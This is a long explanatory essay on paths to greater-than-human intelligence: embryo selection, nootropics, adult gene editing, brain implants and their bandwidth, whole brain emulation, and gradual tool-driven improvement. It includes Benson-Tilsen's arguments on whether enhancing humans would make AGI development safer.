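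A steady gain of 7 IQ points per generation is ordinary breeding, and would happen even if the cleverer children contributed nothing to genetics. In a feedback loop, their intelligence would have to make the next gain larger than it would otherwise have been. If they improved the methods enough to double the gain each generation, the gains would be 7, 14, 28 and 56 points. The total would be 105 points, or 7 SDs, but it would take a century. If each gain were half the previous one, the total would be about 13 points after a century and would never reach 14.

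Iterated embryo selection could achieve several generations' worth of breeding before a child is born. If each round of laboratory selection took six months, five rounds would take two and a half years instead of more than a century. Pregnancy would still take nine months, and the child would need about twenty years to grow up and learn enough to do research, so the whole process would take about 23 years. Doing the laboratory work twice as fast would shorten that by just over a year.

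Very gifted children might start research in their teens. They could then keep improving the methods for forty years, so other people's children would benefit long before the researchers' own were adults. This would make progress smoother, but anyone whose ability depends on the newest method would still have to grow up first. That takes about twenty years, roughly 1,750 times the hundred hours Vinge gave for a hard take-off.

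### The top of the bell curve

A small rise in a group's average greatly increases the number of exceptional people in it. About 32 people in a million now have an IQ above 160, which is 4 SDs above the mean. If the whole group gained 1 SD, 160 would be only 3 SDs above the new mean, and about 1,350 people in a million would score above it, 43 times as many. The number above the old 2 SD mark would rise by a factor of 7, and the number above the old 6 SD mark by a factor of about 290, provided that real abilities follow the bell curve that far.

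Having 43 times as many people with IQs above 160 might not lead to 43 times as many discoveries. The best evidence that differences at this level matter comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Researchers gave 12- and 13-year-olds a college entrance test meant for 17-year-olds, then followed the high scorers for decades. Even within the top 1 per cent, the highest scorers later earned more doctorates and patents and published more scientific papers than those who had only just qualified. The difference in patents and papers remained among people with the same level of degree. High scorers may also have had more encouragement and better jobs, so ability may not explain the whole difference.

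A famous counterexample is the psychologist Lewis Terman's study of about 1,500 very intelligent Californian children, which began in 1921. None of them won a Nobel Prize, but William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, whose scores as boys had been too low for the study, both later won the prize for physics. Their cases show that a childhood test can miss great scientists. The lack of winners in the group shows very little, because the group was so small. If one person in a million of that generation won a science Nobel, and every winner came from the top 1 per cent, then 1,500 people from that 1 per cent would include an average of 0.15 winners.

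None of this research covers people far beyond the existing range of ability. Extra scientists also need posts, equipment and problems ready to be solved. Newton and Leibniz independently invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace independently thought of natural selection. When several people are close to the same discovery, another genius may bring it forward by only a few years. Extra ability would probably matter most for problems that nobody can solve now.

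Shulman and Bostrom call human capital (people's skills and abilities) "a major input to scientific progress". But in 2014 they expected embryo selection on its own to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over the following fifty years. The effects could grow over several generations, and could become very large if eggs and sperm were grown from stem cells.

A rough calculation supports their caution about the first fifty years. Suppose that 3 per cent of babies come from IVF, roughly the share in the United States, and that each gains 7 IQ points. The average for all babies then rises by only 0.2 points, and the number who will score above 160 rises by about 17 per cent. Most people would not notice the difference, though a university might.

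Shulman and Bostrom also expected public debate to intensify once people realized that genetic enhancement could soon be possible. The recent disputes over Nucleus's advertising are a small example, though they have mostly been about whether the product works.

### Would they make AI safer?

Benson-Tilsen wants to go far beyond a gain of a few points per child and create many people 7 SDs above the mean, a level probably nobody has ever reached. His main reason is the danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can. He believes that if anyone builds AGI before researchers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue acceptable goals, everyone will die.

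Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, sets out how human intelligence amplification (HIA) might reduce this risk. One of his arguments is a "reversal test": hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would make AGI safer, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the best. So more intelligence would probably help.

He also argued that good outcomes need more ideas than bad outcomes do. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. AGI is especially demanding, in his view, because a fatal mistake leaves no second attempt, so researchers have to understand the problem in advance rather than learn by trial and error. If millions of human geniuses were already curing diseases, there would be less reason to build AGI. And if nearly all the people who were obviously cleverer than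 today's AI researchers called the work too dangerous, those researchers would find it harder to carry on.

The last argument assumes that very intelligent people would agree with Benson-Tilsen. A commenter on his second essay pointed out that millions of people already have IQs above 145 and almost none of them work on the risks of AI. Some may have considered the danger and judged it small, and most have other careers. In either case, intelligence has not been enough to bring them to his view.

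That essay, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, collects reasons why enhancement might make matters worse, though he doesn't believe all of them. One is that clever people might build AGI sooner. Enhancement would most help research that depends on difficult new ideas, such as theoretical work on AGI. That work is also hard to regulate, because people can do it with ordinary computers, while a government can at least find a large data centre. Companies that train the biggest models could also attract gifted young people with money and status.

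Regulation might not speed up as much as research. It depends on explaining the danger, negotiating and giving politicians time to change their minds, and Benson-Tilsen noted that most people already alive would get little enhancement. Age could make this worse, because enhanced people might enter laboratories in their twenties but not reach senior government posts until their fifties, so for about thirty years only the researchers would be cleverer.

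Speeding up AGI and alignment research equally might not help. Suppose that, without enhancement, AGI would take another 20 years and solving alignment another 30. If enhanced researchers doubled the speed of both, AGI would arrive after 10 years and the alignment solution after 15, still too late. For the solution to come first, they would have to speed up alignment research more than one and a half times as much as AGI research.

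Benson-Tilsen gave a reason to expect the reverse. Work on making AI more capable divides easily into separate experiments, so many moderately clever people can contribute. Alignment researchers, however, must keep many known difficulties in mind at once, and they can't yet test their ideas on a real AGI. He concluded that alignment would gain most from a larger number of extremely clever people.

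This makes his 7 SD goal easier to understand, but the gains he discusses in the essay would produce few such people. He counts 30 or 50 IQ points as strong enhancement. If a million children averaged 50 points above today's mean, with the same spread of scores as today, about 120 of them would be at least 105 points (7 SDs) above it. If the standard deviation shrank from 15 points to 12, only about two would be. Getting many people to that level would require a much larger gain or a very large number of children.

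His most general worry was that enhancement might make people more capable without making them wiser. He compared this to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. IQ is relatively easy to measure, so geneticists can select for it, but nobody has a comparable test of wisdom. The reversal test is also weaker than it looks, because a society adapts to the abilities of its members. Even if higher intelligence would be better in the long run, a sudden rise could weaken laws and customs that now restrain dangerous technology.

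### Too late?

The most practical objection is that the children would grow up too late. Another commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* expected AGI in 5 to 20 years and far superhuman AI 1 to 10 years after that, but thought useful enhancement was about 50 years away, because researchers would want to see one slightly modified generation reach adulthood safely before making larger changes in the next. The commenter called the 50 years a wild guess, and softened the claim that enhancement would be slower than AI from "very clearly" to "quite likely".

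In a reply that is evidently his, Benson-Tilsen estimated that $200 million to $1 billion might make strong genetic enhancement technically possible within 5 or 10 years. The children would then have to grow up, so on these figures the first would start work between about 2050 and 2060, even without regulatory delays.

Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI could arrive within ten years but might also take many decades. The children would have time to grow up if it took decades, or if there were a long pause in AI development. Benson-Tilsen wrote that Yudkowsky, too, recommends human enhancement on the assumption that people first manage to delay AGI. Without a delay, the plan depends on slow AI progress, because the children can't help delay AGI until they have grown up.

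The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes grants from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, planned to give $2 million to $4 million in 2026 to projects on "human self-enhancement and empowerment". Its organizers warned that AI could replace the human species, and hoped that enhancement, especially of intelligence, would let people keep pace with it. Benson-Tilsen was one of the advisers who would recommend projects. The fund expected to announce its recommendations by the end of November, but had apparently not published any for this round by early December. The planned amount is 1 to 2 per cent of the lower estimate of what strong enhancement would cost, so it could pay for early research but not the whole programme.

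### A "sinister elite"

The people who did grow up cleverer might also endanger everyone else. In his 1993 essay, Vinge relayed a reviewer's warning that amplifying individuals' intelligence would create a "sinister elite". He thought automation was already leaving truly productive work to a steadily smaller and more elite part of humanity.

If access to genetic selection were unequal, a few families could produce most of the people with very high IQs. Suppose that 1 per cent of the population gained 28 IQ points over a century and nobody else gained any. The national average would rise by less than a third of a point, but that 1 per cent would supply about 84 per cent of people with IQs above 160. If the families who could afford selection were also rich and well connected, their children would have those advantages as well as higher intelligence.

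In 2005, Vinge reported a different reason to fear enhanced people, which came from his friend Mike Gannis. Gannis argued that human brains carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" from evolution, and that greater intelligence would make any violent impulses more dangerous. He thought a machine designed from scratch could be much less destructive. He added that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first. Vinge accepted the argument but didn't agree that Gannis should be the first.

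Gannis was right that a designed mind need not have a violent past. But its designers still have to give it good aims, and today's AI systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they are not made from nothing. A gifted child is at least a familiar kind of being, who depends on other people for years and can come to care about them. Because the change would take decades, people could see how the first enhanced children turned out before having many more.

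Pearce started from the same inherited hostility and reached the opposite conclusion. He noted that men killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century, and thought unchanged human nature was a greater danger than a runaway AI. He wanted people to edit out the hostility along with the limits on intelligence. But he also predicted that parents would choose children who were happier, faster, more beautiful and cleverer than average, because nobody wants to give birth to a low-status "loser". Parents with that motive might well choose competitiveness over gentleness.

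Vinge proposed two remedies. He thought secret military research on amplifying intelligence could not be banned, so governments and others should strongly encourage public research. He also thought as many people as possible should benefit, partly for fairness and partly because he regarded humanity as a whole as already "a greater-than-human source of wisdom" that technology could draw on step by step. Benson-Tilsen similarly argues for open access, because a minority with sole access to a powerful technology can escape the majority's rules, while universal access also strengthens the majority.

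Public research would make a hidden elite less likely, but it would also make the methods available to any government that wanted to use them secretly. Wide access is harder to achieve with genetics than with most technologies. Even if embryo selection were free and legal, it would leave out parents who conceive without IVF, who are the great majority. Vinge was probably thinking mainly of computers and networks, which adults can start using at any age, whereas embryo selection cannot help anyone already alive.

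## Could adult brains be enhanced, connected or copied?

A method that worked on adults would avoid the twenty-year wait for children to grow up, and researchers could use it on themselves. So far, drugs have raised healthy people's test scores by the equivalent of a few IQ points at most. Brain implants have helped paralysed people communicate but have not made anyone more intelligent. Copying a whole brain into a computer is much further off, but if it worked, it could change the world faster than any other biological route.

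### Drugs and stimulation

Most "smart drugs" are stimulants, which strengthen the chemical signals that keep people alert and attentive. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled trials in which healthy adults took a drug or a placebo and then did mental tests. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) raised scores by 0.21 SDs on average, and by 0.43 SDs on tests of recall. Modafinil, a treatment for narcolepsy, raised them by 0.12 SDs, and amphetamine had no reliable effect. On the IQ scale 0.21 SDs would be about 3 points, but these tests measured narrower skills such as memory and attention, and the benefit wears off with the drug.

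Stimulants may even make people worse at hard problems. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues asked 40 volunteers to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit within a knapsack's weight limit. On the drugs, people worked harder but chose less well. Those who had done better than average on a placebo tended to do worse than average on methylphenidate.

The food supplement creatine works differently, by helping cells store energy. In a 2023 trial with 123 adults, Julia Sandkühler and colleagues estimated a gain of about 1 IQ point on a reasoning test and 2.5 on a memory test, but they couldn't be sure that either gain was real.

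Electrical stimulation has a similar record. A 2016 review by Martha Farah and colleagues found little evidence that passing a weak current through the scalp improves healthy people's working memory, except perhaps by slightly increasing the benefit of practice. Alternating current looks more promising. In 2022 Shrey Grover and colleagues stimulated the brains of 150 people aged 65 and over for 20 minutes a day. After four days the participants remembered more words from a list, and the improvement lasted at least a month. But the treatment may have restored memory lost with age, which is easier than raising a healthy young brain above its natural level.

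Small gains like these probably can't add up to a large one. Different stimulants act on much the same system, and too high a dose makes performance worse. This fits Algernon's law, since evolution could easily have made people more alert if that had no drawbacks.

### Editing or adding neurons

Gene editing could in principle go further, because it could change many parts of the brain's chemistry at once. But an adult brain has about 86 billion neurons, which an editor has to reach individually, whereas an embryo begins as one cell. The usual carrier is a harmless virus with room for only about 4,700 letters of DNA. The best editing tools are larger, so researchers split them between two viruses, and a neuron has to receive both. The immune system may also attack the virus if doctors give a second dose.

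The best results so far come from mice. In 2025 a team that included the chemist David Liu treated newborn mice that carried a mutation causing attacks of paralysis. One treatment corrected up to about half of the copies in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and the mice had fewer attacks and lived longer. But this took only one edit, in a tiny brain that was still growing, while raising intelligence would take hundreds of edits.

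In the earlier example of embryo editing, about 330 edits added 50 IQ points. Suppose a treatment reached half of an adult's neurons and made half of the edits in each. If the benefit fell in proportion, the gain would be 12.5 points. If half of the variants act only before adulthood, it would be about 6. Some certainly do, because they guide how the brain grows. Removing cataracts from a ten-year-old who was born with them usually doesn't give the child normal sight, because the visual cortex has passed the critical period in which its connections form. New genes alone would not reopen such a period.

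As in embryos, each edit could also damage a cell's DNA. Nobody can remove the damaged neurons from a living brain the way a laboratory can discard a damaged embryo.

Benson-Tilsen guesses that adult editing has an "optimistic ceiling" of 2 or 3 standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. He based this on the general obstacles, not on an experiment. At that ceiling, an average adult would become very bright, and someone who started at 145 would reach 175 to 190, close to the highest any human has achieved.

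Surgeons could also add neurons. In 2022 a Stanford team transplanted clumps of human neurons into newborn rats. The neurons grew, connected with the rats' own and responded to touches on the whiskers. Benson-Tilsen has considered implanting more than 100 million neurons in a person, though that would be only about 0.1 per cent of the brain's total. An adult brain may not connect them usefully. One of his critics, who has worked with mice and rats, thought misconnected neurons were a bigger problem than too few neurons.

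### Vinge's bandwidth figures

Vinge's main hope for the brain was connecting it to computers. In his 1993 essay, he measured such connections in bits per second. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, so picking one symbol out of 32 conveys 5 bits. He thought even 100 bits a second would be very useful to stroke patients who could otherwise only choose from menus. The electrodes might not need precise targets, because people could learn to use whichever neurons the electrodes reached.

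He estimated that a connection through the optic nerve could carry about a million bits a second. Engineers would have to understand the fine structure of the visual system and place "an enormous web of electrodes" very precisely. The connection would also take over a channel the brain already uses for sight. Adding a new channel of the same capacity would be "vastly more intractable", since the brain would have no circuits ready to receive it.

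By late 2026, no implant in a person had reached even his lower figure. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, inserts fine threads carrying 1,024 electrodes into the part of the cortex that controls movement. The user tries to move a hand, and software converts the brain activity into cursor movements. According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), Neuralink's users have exceeded 10 bits a second, compared with 8 to 10 for a healthy person using a mouse. In 2017 the best of three Stanford volunteers with an earlier implant managed 3.7, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Many of Neuralink's electrodes don't work. Only 10 to 15 per cent worked in the first patient, and 39 per cent in the second.

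Speech implants record from the brain area that controls the mouth and throat. UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026) describes Casey Harrell, who has 256 electrodes in his brain. ALS gradually destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. Over nearly two years, Harrell used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, at an average of 56 words a minute. In tests, the system got more than 99 per cent of words right from a vocabulary of 125,000. Two paralysed people with an implant for typing reached 22 words a minute, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

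At the usual estimate of about one bit per letter of English, Harrell's 56 words a minute convey about 5 bits a second. If every word in his vocabulary were equally likely, each would convey about 17 bits and his rate would be 16 bits a second, but most words are fairly predictable from the words before them.

| Connection | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Best Stanford volunteer, 2017 | 3.7 |
| Harrell's speech implant | about 5 to 16 |
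| Healthy person using a mouse | 8 to 10 |
| Neuralink cursor | more than 10 |
| Vinge's figure for stroke patients | 100 |
| Connexus implant, animal tests | more than 200 |
| Vinge's figure for the optic nerve | about 1,000,000 |

Paradromics, a rival of Neuralink, makes Connexus. In September the company announced that its first participant was speaking through the device in real time (Paradromics, 2026). She chose her own words and talked to her grandchildren by telephone. The figure of more than 200 bits a second comes from the company's own benchmark in animals and doesn't measure how fast a person could communicate.

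The technology is moving towards ordinary medical use. In late November 2026, Neuralink said US regulators had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the kind companies use to seek permission to sell a device. According to *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026), more than 30 people had taken part in its earlier studies, and people with ALS might be eligible for the new one.

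This is a great achievement for medicine, but it doesn't add intelligence. Harrell could already think of his sentences, and the implant lets him express them without the muscles that no longer work. Even a perfect version would only restore normal speech, which is about 150 words a minute. The physicist Stephen Hawking wrote only a few words a minute in his later years, and people did not think he had become less intelligent.

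A healthy person with a faster connection would gain little for the same reason. A mathematician who has spent a month on a proof is not held up by slow typing. Input is not the obvious limit either, since the eyes already take in far more than anyone can follow consciously. Paradromics' founder, Matt Angle, hopes that implants will let people query and control AI models more effectively. In that case the model would supply most of the extra ability, and someone who typed the same question would get the same answer.

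### A million connections or a few thousand?

Benson-Tilsen doubts that linking a brain to a computer would make anyone much better at solving hard problems, because nobody knows how to write a program whose signals would help neurons think. He is more interested in connecting brain tissue to brain tissue. About half of the human brain is white matter, the long insulated fibres that carry signals between distant regions, compared with about a tenth in rodents. These fibres take up space and use energy, so evolution would probably not have added so many unless they were valuable. Electrodes could read signals in one region and send them by wire to another, faster than a nerve fibre can.

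He thinks this would probably need more than a million connections to have a major effect, while today's implants provide fewer than ten thousand. Adding more electrodes would be dangerous because current ones kill more neurons than they record from. Current electrodes also don't reproduce the signals that neurons send back across their connections, which may matter for learning.

His critic thought that far fewer connections would be enough. In 2022 the neuroscientists Burke Rosen and Eric Halgren estimated that only about 6,200 fibres connect a typical pair of regions in the same half of the cortex, and about 1,300 connect a typical pair on opposite sides. An implant with a few thousand good connections could therefore match a natural link. The critic proposed connecting a brain region, such as one important for mathematics, to simulated brain tissue in a computer. He guessed that if this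 made the brain effectively ten times as large, the user might gain at least 7 SDs within about a month.

The fibre counts show that a useful link could be small, but not that adding one would make much difference. Rosen and Halgren divided each half of the cortex into 180 regions, which makes about 16,000 pairs. At 6,200 fibres a pair, each half already has roughly 100 million fibres connecting its own regions. Surgeons have also cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of some 200 million fibres that joins the two halves, in people with severe epilepsy. The surgery has strange effects on perception but usually changes general intelligence little. If losing 200 million fibres has so little effect on general intelligence, even a million new ones might not add much. The guess of 7 SDs also assumes that the simulated tissue would work well enough to help, which nobody has tested.

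Engineers may find a way around the damage. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a design in which surgeons lay laboratory-grown neurons on the surface of the cortex. The neurons grow into the brain, electrodes or a camera read their activity, and light sends signals back. Living fibres could make many connections while displacing less tissue than wires do, though a patent doesn't show that the design works.

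Benson-Tilsen thinks connecting two people might need a hundred times fewer connections than rewiring one brain, because even a narrow link could share thoughts that are hard to put into words. Vinge expected a superhuman mind to communicate at many bandwidths, some far higher than speech, which would allow parts of a self to be copied and merged.

Existing experiments are nowhere near this. In a 2019 study called BrainNet, two people watched a game like Tetris and decided whether a falling block should turn. Electrodes on their scalps picked up each decision, and magnetic pulses conveyed it to a third person, who could not see where the block had to fit. The groups made the right move about 81 per cent of the time, but each sender conveyed only a yes or no, and speaking would have been faster.

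### How to copy a brain

Whole brain emulation would transfer a particular brain to a computer. The most recent roadmap, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the causes of behaviour inside the brain, from a simulation, which only has to reproduce the behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably invent something. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

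Researchers first record how an animal's neurons behave while it is alive. After it dies, they preserve its brain with chemicals and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. They photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and software traces every neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes to produce a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

To run the map, programmers give each neuron a rule. In a common one, the "leaky integrate-and-fire" model, a neuron's voltage *V* changes according to

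τ d*V*/d*t* = −*V* + *I*

where *I* is the input from other neurons, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks away. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sends a pulse to the neurons it connects to and returns to zero. The map shows where the pulses go but not how strongly each connection acts. Electron microscopes also reveal little about the molecules that determine this, so researchers have to infer it from recordings or guess.

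Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping each neuron cost $16,500 in the first complete connectome, that of a tiny worm, and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain of 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Mammals' neurons are also larger and more complicated, so they take longer to check.

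### Flies, fish and mice

The fruit fly is the most complex animal whose brain researchers have completely mapped. In 2024 a consortium published a map of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a model of that brain to a simulated body, which walked and groomed its antennae. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that the virtual fly can't form memories, because its connections never change. The map also covered only the brain. A fly's nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, controls its legs, so the mapped wiring alone could not have produced the stepping.

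In September 2026 researchers filled that gap with a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map to date. It contains about 166,700 neurons. The project took ten years and 44 person-years of checking, according to the Chinese AI outlet 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026). At that rate, checking a map of a human brain would take about 23 million person-years.

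Within days, enthusiasts were using the map to "play" video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) explained that nobody had uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations he could check did not cover the whole path from sensation to movement. The maker of one, a virtual fly that slices blocks in time to music, admitted that it could play only the one track it had learned.

More careful work joins the map to a realistic body. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), a China Science Daily report, describes a model that researchers from the Janelia campus in Virginia presented in November 2026. The model links the fly's neurons to 96 leg muscles and thousands of sensory bristles and other receptors. When the researchers prompted it to turn left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed patterns like those in living flies. This is better evidence than lifelike walking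 because it compares the model's neural activity with that of real flies.

An experiment at the University of Washington shows why the difference matters. Tuthill and his colleagues connected a worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them (*The digital sphinx*, Tuthill 2026). The virtual fly walked much like a real one, although worms have no legs. With enough training of the network in between, almost any wiring might produce convincing behaviour.

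Work on fish and mice is less advanced. By September 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers had imaged several whole brains of young zebrafish in enough detail to see individual connections, and were still correcting the maps. In mice, they could record the activity of about a million cortical neurons at once. The largest detailed map of mouse cortex that also includes neural activity, published in 2025, covers about a cubic millimetre, roughly one five-hundredth of the brain. Later that year, a team that included the Allen Institute simulated nearly ten million neurons, approximately a whole mouse cortex, on a Japanese supercomputer. They built the model from data on many animals, so it was not a copy of any particular mouse.

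Nobody has yet recorded every pulse from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend first emulating worms, fish and flies faithfully to learn which details matter, while developing cheaper methods for mammals. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

The details of the brain that matter for intelligence may be the hardest to get. Benson-Tilsen argues that researchers understand what neurons do in less than a second much better than changes that take seconds to days. An emulated scientist would need those slower changes to learn anything. Without them, she might recognize a colleague but be unable to remember their conversation.

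### When the brain becomes software

A working emulation would start with everything its original had learned, and people could copy it like a file. If it stored 10 bytes for each of 100 trillion connections, it would take up a million gigabytes, which a link carrying 100 gigabits a second could copy in about 22 hours. Raising and training another human expert takes about 25 years. A route that began with slow biology could therefore end within Vinge's hundred hours.

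Zanichelli and colleagues think the main limits on computers for running the copies are memory and communication between chips. They report trial simulations that approach the scale of a human brain, but with very simplified neurons. If adequate computers were the last requirement to be met, the first emulations would be slow and expensive, and their numbers would grow as prices fell. If the brain science came last, there might already be enough computers to run thousands of fast copies, a situation AI researchers call a hardware overhang.

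Running the copies faster or making more of them would not make them think better than the original. Vinge suspected that a mind whose capacity never grew would resemble a "repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. At a thousand times human speed, an emulation would reach that age in a few calendar years, although its owners could restart it from an earlier copy.

Researchers could improve an emulation much more easily than a living brain. They could change some connections in one copy, give it and an unchanged copy the same problems, and keep whichever did better. A biohacker would need hundreds of volunteers to detect a gain of 2 IQ points, whereas the copies would be identical except for the change, and fast ones could finish a year of tests in nine hours. If the copies had human feelings, though, this would mean experimenting on people and deleting those who did worse.

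Benson-Tilsen worries that brain emulations would acquire distorted values, because the deep brain structures that shape what people want are more varied than the cortex and therefore harder to model. He also fears that researchers who had learned how the cortex solves problems, but could not yet reproduce the rest of a person, might use that knowledge to build a powerful AI with no human motives.

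## Could there be a gradual Cognitive Revolution?

People might also become much better thinkers without new genes, drugs or implants. In a gradual Cognitive Revolution, they would keep improving their schools, tools, organizations and knowledge of the mind until they could routinely do things that would have looked superhuman at the start. Slow changes have transformed the world before, so the idea is reasonable. But people increasingly use machines that do the thinking for them, which makes it harder to tell whether the improvement is in human minds or in the machines.

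The name "Cognitive Revolution" has two older uses. Some historians, including Yuval Noah Harari in *Sapiens*, apply it to a change in human thought and language about 70,000 years ago. Psychologists apply it to the 1950s, when George Miller, Noam Chomsky and others began to study the mind as a system that processes information. More recently, *The Cognitive Revolution*, an essay from the venture-capital firm Sequoia, compares neural networks taking over mental work to engines taking over the work of muscles. Nobody seems to have a clear claim to coining the name for a slow improvement in human thinking.

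Arithmetic is an early example of such an improvement. Medieval European merchants did their sums by moving counters on a board, and multiplying large numbers took skill and time. Hindu-Arabic numerals and cheap paper let them use a written method that ten-year-olds now learn at school. Inventing calculus took mathematicians as able as Newton and Leibniz, but hundreds of thousands of teenagers now pass exams in it every year. Students today inherit better methods than medieval clerks had, though their brains are no better.

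The science of the mind has so far produced narrower improvements. In a study published in 1980, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University had a student of ordinary ability practise remembering strings of digits for about 230 hours. He went from remembering seven digits to about 80, partly by treating groups of them as running times, but he could still remember only about six letters. Training in probability carries over better. In an American forecasting tournament that began in 2011, about an hour of such training made volunteers' predictions of world events roughly 10 per cent more accurate over the following year.

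### Tools for making better tools

*Intelligence augmentation*, an online reading list begun in the 1990s, groups machines with memory training, early schooling and genetic changes as ways to raise intelligence. It refers readers to Ashby and Engelbart, pioneers of using machines for this purpose.

In 1956 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published a design for an "intelligence-amplifier". He suggested that intellectual power might be the ability to select the right answer from many possible ones, and that machines could amplify this ability as engines amplify muscle power. The user would only have to specify how to recognize a solution, and the machine would try different settings until it found one.

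Ashby knew that blind search is hopeless for large problems. A hundred yes-or-no choices have about 10³⁰ combinations, and a machine that tried a billion a second would need some 40 trillion years to try them all. If the user can test each choice separately, 200 tries are enough. Dividing up a problem better can therefore help far more than using a faster machine.

In 1960 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider called for a "man-computer symbiosis", in which people would set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work. He had timed his own working day and found that about 85 per cent of his thinking time went on preparing to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. A computer that removed all this preparation would have let him work almost seven times as fast, but this would have been a one-time gain.

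Licklider did not expect the partnership to last for ever. He cited a US Air Force estimate that machines would not do much important military thinking on their own before 1980. That left about five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, although he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500".

The American engineer Douglas Engelbart wanted to improve people's ability to make improvements. In a 1962 report, he argued for treating a trained person and that person's language, tools and methods as a single system to be improved. To show how much the tools matter, he tied a pencil to a brick and found that writing with it was slow and clumsy. He wanted his own research team to use each new tool to develop the next, in a feedback loop like Good's but with people in it. He later called this strategy bootstrapping.

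### Why Engelbart's project did not run away

Hanson discussed this strategy in a 2008 blog post later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He imagined a company called UberTool that uses a set of tools to improve one another and keeps the results to itself until it can take over most of the world's industries. He wrote that tools often help improve other tools, but that such "storms" of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

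Engelbart came closer to running an UberTool than anyone else Hanson knew of, although he never suggested that his team might take over the world. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Bad luck with funders can't be the whole explanation, because if the tools had made the team vastly more productive, it could have supported itself by selling what it made. Hanson pointed out that the tools did not even make the team radically better at improving tools.

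Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users. Yudkowsky put more weight on how quickly a project's output becomes an input to its next round, and thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not.

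Simple arithmetic supports both of them. Suppose a team of programmers spends a fifth of its time editing and sharing text, and new tools double the speed of this work. The whole team becomes about 11 per cent faster. Doubling the speed again adds only another 6 per cent, and even instant editing would make the team only 25 per cent faster than at the start. The gains from the loop shrink towards zero unless somebody also improves the other four fifths of the work.

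Engelbart's ideas spread through other laboratories and companies until billions of people used them. His project failed to give his group a runaway lead, but it is a good example of a gradual revolution, in which no single group pulls far ahead. Hanson thought farming and industry had spread in much the same way, because information about them leaked to competitors.

### Slow revolutions in the past

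Hanson divides economic history into three periods, or growth modes, each with its own typical growth rate. His essay in the same 2008 issue of *IEEE Spectrum* as Vinge's gives approximate doubling times for them. The last column is calculated from those figures.

| Growth mode | Time for the economy to double | Growth in 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | 0.007 per cent |
| Farming | 900 years | 2 per cent |
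| Industry | 15 years | 220 per cent |

Amid good and bad harvests, no farmer could have noticed growth of 2 per cent per generation. Yet over 10,000 years, an economy growing at that rate doubles eleven times and becomes about 2,000 times as large. Even the Industrial Revolution began slowly, with income per person in Britain probably growing by less than 1 per cent a year until the 1830s.

But Hanson's figures give little reason to expect a slow change next time. The economy grew more than 250 times faster under farming than under foraging, and 60 times faster under industry than under farming. From such ratios he suggested that another jump could produce an economy that doubles in a week to a month. Each earlier transition also took less time than one doubling at the old speed, which would now mean less than 15 years. This is a weak basis for a forecast, because there have been only two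 jumps and the prehistoric figures are partly guesswork. Still, a Cognitive Revolution that began gradually might not stay gradual.

The Blaze's opinion piece *God-tier AI* draws the opposite lesson from history. It describes civilization as a system that already improves itself, making steady gains while each advance takes more effort. There is good evidence for the extra effort. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But the gains have hardly been steady if the economy's doubling time fell from 900 years to 15.

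A much older change may have been more directly about thinking. *A Second Human Singularity?*, a blog post from the Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute at Oxford, describes some researchers' view that human brains have not changed biologically in the past 60,000 to 70,000 years. On this view, people's abilities kept growing because they had recognized that others have minds, which made them far better at teaching and learning. Each generation could then add to what the last one knew.

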